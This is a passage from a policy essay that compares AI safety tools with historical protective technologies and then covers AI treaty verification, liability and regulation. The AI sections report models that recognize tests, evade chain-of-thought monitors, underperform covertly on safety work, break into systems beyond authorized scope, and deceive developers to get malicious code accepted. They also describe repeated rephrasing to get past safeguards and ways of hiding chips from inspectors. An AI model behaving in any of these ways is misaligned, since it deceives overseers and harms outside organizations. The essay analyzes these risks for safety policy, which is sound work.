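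A partial shift toward defense may make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because peace then requires few weapons, and worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is expensive and any wars are large. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and cheaper. This result comes from a simplified model of states, so applying it to vaccines or asteroids would be rash.

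### Can anyone measure the balance?

Many scholars doubt that the offense-defense balance is a useful idea. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) reviews their objections. Most weapons can serve both attack and defense, and governments often misjudge which side has the advantage. The theory's main prediction is that war is more likely when conquest is easy, but critics say that one well-known definition of the balance includes so many factors, from geography to diplomacy, that this prediction becomes circular. Several researchers tested whether the balance could explain who won battles or how often wars broke out, and concluded that it could not.

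Technology may also matter less than the theory suggests. A common rule is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* challenged such rules by examining railroads, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. How armies use their forces affects the outcome as much as the size of the forces or the quality of their equipment, according to a 2005 review of *Military Power*, Stephen Biddle's 2004 book on land warfare. Jervis accepted part of this point. Tanks led the German breakthrough in France in 1940, but French tanks might have stopped it if they had been properly concentrated.

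Cyberattacks are a useful test because many officials assume that they favor offense. Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that a fair comparison has to include an operation's value to each side as well as its cost, and that the skill of the organizations involved matters a great deal. Slayton examined Stuxnet, a cyberattack that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. According to a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and was relatively ineffective. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance (2025)* reports that scholars have reached no consensus on cyber conflict in general, though they seem to lean toward the view that offense has the advantage.

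These criticisms refute the idea that a single balance between attack and defense holds for a whole era or class of weapons, but they are much weaker against narrower comparisons. Lynn-Jones, who defends the theory, recommends studying several specific balances instead of searching for a single one. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) notes that critics consider the ratio of attack to defense spending impossible to measure, but still thinks that technology, together with geography and human skill, affects whether a government expects aggression to succeed with acceptable losses.

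Analysts can compare the costs of attack and defense for missile defense because they can specify the target, the attacker and the size of the attack. The estimates are rough, but when countering another missile costs the defender many times what the missile costs the attacker, moderate errors do not change which side has the cost advantage. Analysts cannot make the same comparison for coded locks because nobody has published what it would cost to defeat one.

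Whether a technology is "defense-dominant" depends on the setting. Interceptors worked well enough against Iran's conventional missiles in 2024, but the same success rate would be disastrous against nuclear warheads. A coded lock protects a weapon only while unauthorized people don't have the code. The design still matters, since a lock that disables the weapon after a few wrong guesses is stronger in almost any setting. But better training, wider coverage or a different target can change the balance between offense and defense without any new invention.

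### Few cases, treaties and late arrivals

Seven hand-picked cases are too few to prove which conditions matter. If a condition has no effect and each case has a 50 percent chance of meeting it, the chance that it is present in all six successes and absent in the one failure is 1 in 128. With seven such conditions, the chance that at least one fits this pattern by accident is about 5 percent. If two of the seven judgments for each condition could reasonably go either way, that chance rises to about 20 percent. The person making the judgments also knows which technologies succeeded, which makes it more tempting to choose answers that fit the pattern.

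Comparisons within a case help because more of the background stays the same. Companies replaced CFCs quickly in spray cans, where cheap substitutes existed, and more slowly in refrigerators. American officials shared the idea of a simple lock with the Soviet Union but withheld complex ones from China. These comparisons suggest that cost and safe sharing matter, though other circumstances differed too. The best support for the importance of costly adaptation is the arithmetic of missile defense, which does not depend on the number of cases.

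Treaties can't explain all of these successes, because the asteroid surveys, the coded locks and the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines did not depend on one. The objection that treaties deserve the credit rather than technologies is stronger for CFCs and nuclear tests, but dividing the credit may be impossible. Suppose a treaty alone would have cut CFC production by 20 percent, substitutes alone by 10 percent, and the two together by 99 percent. Without the treaty, the reduction would be 89 percentage points smaller, and without the substitutes it would be 79 points smaller. These add up to far more than 99 because each made the other more effective. In such a case it makes more sense to ask what the technology added to the treaty than which of them was responsible.

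Several protections also arrived late. The ozone hole had already formed when governments restricted CFCs, and COVID-19 had killed about 1.5 million people before the first mRNA vaccine was authorized. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that differential technology development can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. That is convincing when harm builds up over time, because a late protection can prevent further harm, but not when a catastrophe happens all at once. The historical record probably makes delay look less dangerous than it is, since nobody can study a case in which delay ended civilization.

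### Would faster growth in general lower the risk?

Differential technology development requires someone to choose which technologies to speed up. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that speeding up technology as a whole can also lower the total risk of an existential catastrophe, even if it raises the risk for a while.

The argument starts with how long a society spends at each level of technology. Suppose humanity faces a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.1 percent for 50 years, then 0.3 percent for another 50, before it becomes safe. The yearly risks add up to 0.20, and the chance of survival is *e*<sup>−0.20</sup>, or about 82 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, each period lasts 25 years, the total falls to 0.10, and the chance of survival rises to about 90 percent. Stopping at a level that still carries some risk would make a catastrophe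 inevitable in the long run.

Wealth strengthens the argument because, as people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and a long future becomes more valuable, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Risk may then rise at first and later fall. In one example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the current risk at 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival at about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

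This result depends on several assumptions:

- The risk eventually falls fast enough for long-term survival to be possible. If it does not, a catastrophe is certain at any speed.
- The risk comes from having dangerous technologies, not from the process of introducing them. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, developing the same inventions faster makes no difference in the basic model. If introducing many at once adds danger, acceleration can increase the total risk.
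- Protective technologies and policies keep pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up the dangerous part alone reduces the chance of survival to zero.
- Governments respond to risk reasonably well. The effect of wealth is strongest if they choose the best policy, and a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result.

The historical cases give mixed support to the last two assumptions. Richer countries restricted CFCs first and helped poorer ones pay for substitutes, as the argument about wealth would predict. But the United States was rich enough to fund the search for 140-meter asteroids on time and did not. Negotiating treaties and installing locks took years for reasons that had little to do with the pace of invention.

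Faster growth can be dangerous if institutions do not speed up along with technology. If a danger doubles every ten years and governments take 15 years to respond, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 before they act. If faster progress makes it double every five years and the delay stays the same, it grows by a factor of eight. Richer governments might act sooner, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner could argue, but their model does not establish that they would.

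The case for general acceleration is therefore weakest where protection depends on slow institutions rather than following reliably from wealth and science. Supporters of general acceleration can still favor some technologies over others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They favor well-targeted measures to reduce risk that do little to slow general progress. Coded locks, asteroid surveys and early vaccine research all fit that description.

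## How AI safety tools compare with the earlier technologies

AI developers rely on four main kinds of tool to lower the risks of their models, the trained systems behind chatbots and similar products. They use evaluations and interpretability research to look for dangerous abilities and behavior. Safeguards and access limits keep dangerous abilities from people who might misuse them. AI that finds and fixes software flaws makes computers harder to attack. Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, because a misaligned model could do harm without any human attacker.

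Each tool resembles at least one of the earlier technologies, but no tool matches one exactly. The table compares the tools on some of the conditions from the historical cases, and its entries are again judgments.

| Tool | Closest earlier cases | Can the danger adapt? | Measurable goal | Works without a further decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and interpretability | asteroid surveys, test monitoring | yes, if the model recognizes a test | partly | no |
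| Safeguards and access limits | coded locks | yes, users can keep trying or switch models | partly | yes |
| Finding and fixing flaws | pathogen surveillance, vaccines | yes, attackers can use similar tools | yes | no, someone has to install the fix |
| Alignment training | substitutes for CFCs | unclear | only for known failures | yes |

### Tests that a model may recognize

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and records what the model does. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model can break into a simulated computer network. Others measure alignment by giving the model a chance to cheat or to exceed its instructions. Like an asteroid survey, an evaluation gives people information about a danger but does not change the danger.

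If a model behaves well in all of 300 independent tests, it probably misbehaves less than 1 percent of the time in similar situations. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance of no failures would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. But if the model recognizes 270 of the tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do elsewhere, only the other 30 are informative, and they can rule out only rates above about 10 percent. If it recognizes all 300, the results give no information about its behavior outside tests.

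This problem, called evaluation awareness, is growing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), found more signs of evaluation awareness in the newer model. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading over time. That may be right, but a model that recognizes a test might behave just as well outside it. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

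A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's model, Claude, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet.

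Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe hidden misalignment, and that its protections would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. It acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

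An asteroid catalogue stays useful for about a century, but an alignment evaluation may be out of date within months. If a model is considered safe mainly because its abilities are limited, each more capable model needs a new safety argument. Alignment evaluations also lack an agreed measure, such as the magnitude and yield that seismologists could argue about. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

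### Looking inside the model

AI developers have one large advantage over seismologists because they own the model they are examining. They can repeat a test thousands of times, read the model's records and study its inner workings.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can read this text, along with the model's actions, and flag anything suspicious. But this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to. GPT-6.2 Astra was better still at evading them in some tests. These results mostly show what the models can do when instructed, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.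 Still, OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of checking alignment that don't depend on the written reasoning.

Interpretability research may provide evidence that test scores alone cannot. It studies the numbers a model computes as it works, to find out what information they represent and how they affect the output. In 2025, for example, Anthropic weakened a pattern of activity that appeared when Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated a situation as a test, and found somewhat more misaligned behavior in some cases. This suggests that recognizing tests had improved the model's results.

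Researchers can also check such methods on a model with a known defect, as the United States and the Soviet Union used explosions of known yield to check their seismic formulas. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a group at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability and other methods. The fourth failed, but it could use only the model's answers, not its internal numbers or training data. The results are encouraging, though a planted defect may be easier to find than one that develops by itself during training.

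Monitoring also fails when nobody looks in the right place. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in records that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records with an automatic filter, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the filter picked out. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5<sup>4</sup>), so the result is moderately good evidence that few remain. The evidence would be stronger if the scan's designers had not already known what the four incidents looked like.

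Detection still prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A developer that finds a problem can delay a release or retrain the model. Either is much easier than deflecting an asteroid, but the developer may lose customers.

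### Locks on models that others can copy

Developers combine several safeguards against misuse. They train models to refuse certain requests, and they run separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them. They can also send risky requests to a less capable model. According to the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026), Anthropic passes cybersecurity requests made to Claude Opus 5.5 to one older model and flagged biology requests to another. OpenAI makes its models refuse more often for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A stricter measure is to reserve a model's least restricted version for approved organizations.

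An AI safeguard, like a coded lock on a bomb, is part of the dangerous technology, so the technology's owner has to accept it. It also protects only while it is switched on, as the all-zero Minuteman codes showed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, which the UK's AI Security Institute tested with internet access and no cyber safeguards, went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

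There is some evidence that AI safeguards stop people from misusing models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. There is no comparable public record for nuclear locks, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how far the attempts to misuse its models would have got without the safeguards.

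AI safeguards differ from coded locks on nuclear weapons in two ways. A modern nuclear lock disables the weapon after a few wrong codes, but someone trying to get around a model's safeguards can rephrase a request many times and open new accounts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, at least one of 1,000 independent attempts will succeed about 63 percent of the time. However, a company can watch for repeated attempts and repair a weakness for every user at once, while engineers had to install nuclear locks weapon by weapon. The repairs don't always last. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much harder to manipulate than its predecessor, but resistance declined in the GPT-6.2 models, and OpenAI had to adjust which high-risk requests they refuse.

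The more serious difference is that someone blocked by one AI model's safeguards may be able to download a similar model, while a thief who can't unlock a bomb has no such alternative. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run these "open-weight" models and remove their safeguards. Nielsen also points out that small teams with limited resources can often build systems that outperform today's leading ones within a few years. A safeguard on one company's model therefore protects for only a limited time.

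The value of a lock that only delays misuse depends on what people do during the delay. Suppose defenders with early access to a model can fix 10 percent of the remaining weak points in their systems each month. They would fix 27 percent in three months (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>) and 72 percent in a year. If they do nothing, the lock only postpones the harm, as a lock on a stolen nuclear weapon does if nobody tries to recover the weapon.

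The newest models stay closed, so the most dangerous abilities at any moment are behind safeguards, but an attacker may not need the newest model. Once an open-weight model is good enough to help with a particular kind of attack, safeguards on closed models do little to prevent that attack. They remain useful for abilities that open-weight models lack, and against people who would not bother to run a model themselves.

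### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

An AI system can search a program's code for mistakes that an attacker could exploit, run the program to check whether a suspected flaw is real, and draft a fix. The program's maintainers then have to confirm the report, test a fix and release it, and users have to install it. Like pathogen surveillance, this process has to find the problem, and like a vaccine program, it has to reach the people at risk.

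AI has become very good at finding security flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This gives attackers a way in, but defenders who find the same flaws still have to get them fixed.

Most of the delay in fixing software flaws is likely to come after they are discovered. An AI system can search many programs at once, but a maintainer still has to review each report, and many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. If the volunteers can check and fix 10 flaws a month and AI systems report 50, the backlog grows by 40 a month.

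Large companies can shorten the delay. Microsoft has released security fixes on a monthly schedule since October 2003. Unlike a volunteer project, it has paid engineers and a system that sends updates directly to its customers' computers.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of software flaws, in which defenders eventually win, depends on the defenders fixing every flaw they find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 80 of them independently. If the defenders fix all 80 they find, the attackers can expect to use 80 × 20 ÷ 100 = 16 flaws. If the defenders fix half of what they find, the number rises to 48. If they fix only 5 percent, it is about 77, compared with 80 if they fix none.

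The long-run result also depends on how quickly programmers add new flaws. If they add 100 a month and defenders fix 5 percent of the existing flaws each month, the number of flaws settles at 2,000 (100 ÷ 0.05). If AI helps defenders fix 25 percent a month, the number settles at 400. But if AI also lets programmers write five times as much code with the same rate of mistakes, the number returns to 2,000.

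Defenders seem likely to gain where one organization can quickly find flaws, fix them and update the software. They may lose ground in old or abandoned software, such as the programs in medical and industrial equipment that owners rarely update. The comparison with vaccines is closest there, because an uninstalled fix, like an unused dose, protects no one. A software fix has an advantage over a vaccine in that the repaired flaw doesn't evolve, but publishing the fix can show attackers what was wrong before everyone has installed it.

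### Training models to behave

A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text, then trains it further to give better answers and take better actions. In reinforcement learning, a common method for this further training, people or other AI systems score the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In alignment training, the scores also reflect honesty and respect for limits. When this works, it resembles a substitute for CFCs, because it prevents the bad behavior and nobody has to detect or block it.

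Some measured gains are large. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The fall from 48 percent to zero is hard to interpret because OpenAI designed the test after an incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated the incident, suspects that OpenAI removed specific bad behaviors without changing the tendencies that caused them. Suppose a model has 20 kinds of bad behavior and the developer knows about 12. Training that removes those 12 would bring the test score to zero but leave the other eight. OpenAI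 cautioned in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that imitated the incidents of that summer, GPT-6 Astra still deceived simulated software developers to get malicious code accepted.

CFCs are a warning for AI safety tools because they removed the known dangers of refrigerators but created one that nobody had thought to test for. Scientists could later measure the damage in the atmosphere without relying on the manufacturers. Alignment has no comparable independent measure, and Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests.

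Developers can also use AI systems to help with this research. This is most promising for failures that are already well understood and easy to measure, because AI agents can then try many ideas and keep the ones that work.

AI safety tools are less likely to succeed against failures that nobody has described or that a model hides. Methods that work on small models may fail on much larger ones. Agents that are good at improving scores but poor at judging which problems matter could make fast progress on the wrong problems.

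A misaligned model might also do safety research badly on purpose. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforms on safety tasks, according to Transformer. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it probably could not catch the model if the model tried to underperform covertly. Williams's worry does not establish that this is happening, but weak research is hard to recognize as sabotage because nobody knows in advance how good the result should have been.

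Experts disagree about how far current methods will carry over to stronger models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considered most models of the time fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Nielsen raises a different limit, that aligning one developer's model does not align the models that rivals or enemies build. A refrigerator with a safer coolant reduces harm to the ozone layer even if other refrigerators still use CFCs, but one well-behaved model may do little to offset another that is both capable and dangerous.

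### Tools that also help sell AI

Several of these tools make AI more useful, which gives companies a reason to develop them without public support. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra's alignment as a reason to delegate work to it with more confidence. A customer who trusts a model to stay within its instructions can give it longer tasks and check it less often. If the customer trusts the model more than its training justifies, doing so becomes a form of risk compensation.

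AI that finds software flaws also has willing buyers, but the same skill helps attackers. Automated alignment research has a similar problem, since an agent that can plan experiments and improve a training method could also work on capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether automation is speeding up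 safety research more than the development of stronger models, as differential technology development would require.

Safeguards cost money and turn away some legitimate users. Amodei lists Anthropic's strong biological safeguards among the company's commercially costly steps. But safeguards can also make it acceptable to release a stronger model. OpenAI strengthened its protections and then broadly released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Similarly, American commanders accepted coded locks on nuclear weapons because the locks let them spread the weapons more widely. Whether safeguards make the world safer in such cases depends on how well they hold and on whether the company would have released the model without them.

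Monitoring brings in the least money. OpenAI now checks for misaligned behavior whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for an outside customer, and says this takes significant computing power. Customers may not notice the benefit, so a competitor could cut its costs by not monitoring.

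## Whether the missing conditions can be created for AI

A company that pays for careful monitoring can lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that slows its AI development may fall behind a rival. An agreement could remove these disadvantages, but each side would need a way to check that the other is complying. AI safety tools also lack an agreed measure of success, steady demand from buyers, and time. There are proposals for creating each of these conditions, and many have precedents in the earlier cases.

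### Checking an agreement on AI

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Most detailed treaty proposals therefore limit computing, which inspectors can observe much more easily than they can measure a model's abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban large-scale training but let chips keep running existing AI services. Inspectors could restrict the connections between chips, because training needs faster links than answering users' questions does. They could also measure a site's power use and heat from outside. The draft's main precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly supplements its inspections of nuclear sites with round-the-clock surveillance equipment.

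In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work of controlling AI chips into three tasks and ask which becomes impossible first as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls. They expect that inspectors could prevent people from using registered chips in ways that break the rules, by cutting the power if necessary. Tracking new chips also looks feasible, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

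The hardest task is finding chips that somebody has already hidden. The research group Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the buildings that house them. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners, so hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably do better. Still, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because searching for secret data centers looks so difficult.

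How well a search could work depends on the size of the site. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated what American electricity records could reveal. The smallest site in the study has 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip. That is the most anyone could own without registering them under MIRI's draft.

| Hidden site | Power use | What could reveal it |
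|---|---|---|
| 16 chips on their own meter | 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes | steady use, day and night, in the electricity records |
| 16 chips behind a larger user's meter | 26 kilowatts out of at least 130 | a visit by inspectors |
| 20,000 chips in one place | 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes | satellite images, or visits to about 50 large industrial sites |

A small AI training site with its own meter stands out because it runs at nearly full power all the time, while most businesses use far less power at night and typically average about half their peak. In one sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had such a steady load. Power companies already use electricity data to find hidden users. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers stole power at up to about 4,000 sites at a time, each using roughly as much as 16 AI chips. The power company compared the electricity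 entering each part of its network with the amount recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Chips behind a factory's meter are harder to find, but a secret project spread over many sites gives inspectors many chances to find it. Suppose a project hides 20,000 chips in 1,250 groups of 16. Inspectors who visit a random 0.24 percent of the possible sites have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group (1 − 0.9976<sup>1,250</sup>). If the project instead uses ten sites of 2,000 chips, inspectors must visit 26 percent of the possible sites for the same chance, but far fewer factories are large enough to hide that many chips. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need about 30,000 visits, roughly the number of workplace safety inspections it carries out each year.

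Under a treaty, inspectors must be likely to discover any project large enough to matter before it succeeds, but they don't have to find every chip. Parshall's target is to find a secret training run of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations within two years, because newer chips and methods would overtake a run that lasted longer. A run of that size would need the 20,000 chips shown in the table.

This standard gets harder to meet over time. A one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1957, but the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Satellites reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts. If better methods let developers do the same work with a third less computing each year, a 32-megawatt project would drop below that level in about three years. At today's rate of progress, which Parshall puts at threefold a year, it would drop below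 that level in little more than a year.

The more serious objection is that a cheating government controls its own electricity records. Parshall's method suits a government looking for secret projects on its own territory. Between rival states, one side could falsify the data or build an off-grid power plant, a possibility Parshall leaves for later work. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines another hiding place, though it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train a leading model. Rivals would therefore need inspectors on each other's territory, which the test ban negotiators failed to agree on in 1963.

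No treaty limits AI training yet. The nearest thing to an agreement between the two leading countries, the United States and China, is a hotline for reporting incidents, which the White House took steps to set up in September 2026, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny of RAND has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI," named after the coded locks on nuclear weapons. He also served on the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government and in 2021 recommended talks with Russia and China on how military AI could affect stability in a crisis. The commission also wanted both countries to promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

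AI chips could be fitted with a literal lock. Under one proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten list, a chip's built-in software would let it work only with a valid license. A chip moved to a secret site would stop working when its license ran out. But millions of existing chips have no such lock, and foreign buyers would worry that the supplier could switch off their computers, much as Pakistani officials feared a hidden switch in American nuclear locks.

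The broader idea is to give rivals safety technology because their accidents could hurt everyone. Ding's nuclear cases suggest that a country can build a simple tool once it knows the idea, while a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together. Many AI safety tools seem simple enough to share in a published paper. A Chinese developer that reads about using one AI system to check another's actions can build its own version without seeing any American code. The same is true of a rule that blocks users after repeated suspicious requests, or a method for planting a defect in a model to test whether people can find it.

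Other tools are harder to hand over. Interpretability methods have to fit a particular model, and a developer who wants help with them may have to reveal how the model works. Tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons contain dangerous information. Both sides of a treaty have to trust the equipment used to check compliance.

An encryption standard may be a better precedent for such equipment than the nuclear lock. In 1997 the US government invited cryptographers from around the world to propose a new cipher and let anyone try to break the candidates. A Belgian design won, and people in rival countries now use it because they can examine how it works, which they couldn't do with a secret lock. But intelligence agencies have tried to weaken other encryption standards, so an open process helps only if enough independent experts check the result.

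The main argument against sharing is that a safety method may also make a rival's AI more capable. For example, training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. This objection is weaker for tools that keep terrorists and criminals from misusing models, since both governments would benefit and neither would gain much militarily.

So far the two governments have mostly exchanged assurances. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to what the commission had wanted from China. Neither side has a technical means of checking whether the other keeps this promise.

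### Who would pay for safety

Nielsen restates the alignment problem as a problem of institutions. A liberal society, including its markets, would have to give strong priority to protective technologies while keeping its liberal values, and Nielsen thinks many such societies do not do this now. Markets underinvest in safety when someone else bears most of the harm. Suppose a $50 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, which saves society $1 billion on average. If the company would have to pay for only 2 percent of the damage, the safeguard saves the company an average of $20 million, which is less than it costs.

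Liability changes this by making the company pay for more of the harm. American courts can already hold companies responsible for damage they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave this liability intact, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit by showing that it had followed the rules. Amodei and Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) both think that liability alone can't ensure safety. No company can pay for a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity, and the courts might not survive to order payment. Liability therefore works best against smaller harms, although a company that prevents those may prevent some larger ones too.

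Compulsory insurance would make AI developers pay every year for a distant risk, and insurers might charge careful developers less. Nuclear power is the closest precedent. American reactor owners have had to carry insurance since 1957, but the law caps the total they can owe. The cap leaves the public to bear the largest losses, which matter most here. Insurers would also have trouble setting a price, because they rely on past claims and there has been no AI catastrophe.

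Purchase commitments worked for COVID-19 vaccines because governments could specify exactly what they would pay for, namely doses of a vaccine that regulators had authorized. The best match in AI is software repair. A government could promise a fixed sum for each serious flaw fixed in widely used free software, which would help the volunteer maintainers who can't keep up with AI-generated reports of flaws. The government would need independent reviewers, because paying for each repair also rewards people who exaggerate flaws or plant them.

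Prizes have a similar limitation. In 2025 the US defense research agency DARPA gave $4 million to the winners of a contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws. The organizers had planted flaws in the programs and could count how many each team repaired. Nobody can yet score an alignment contest this way, because a model might win by recognizing the test and behaving well only while it is being tested.

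Research grants suit this kind of problem better. Public funders supported work on mRNA for decades without knowing which project would produce a vaccine. Britain's AI Security Institute started a fund for outside alignment research in 2025 with about £15 million, a tiny fraction of what companies spend on building stronger models. Governments could increase such funding quickly, but choosing projects would be harder because the best judges of alignment research often work for the companies whose models the research is meant to check.

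Amodei relies partly on another kind of demand, from employees. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate, and objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build dangerous AI faster. Competition for staff can spread a good practice, but it doesn't show whether that practice is enough.

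### Tests that governments can require

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The US government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order called for companies to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils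 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), but the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law that would go further. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with employee-level access. It would also limit how fast AI can help improve itself and let the government control the pace of development more generally. States could still pass stricter rules in most areas.

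A model may recognize an ordinary test, but evaluators working inside the company could also look at training records and at how staff use the model before its release. Close access also helped in the joint nuclear experiment of 1988, when a cable beside the bomb settled a question that distant seismometers could not. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with evaluators inside the company. A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also limit what they see or publish, and a legal right of access would make such limits harder to impose.

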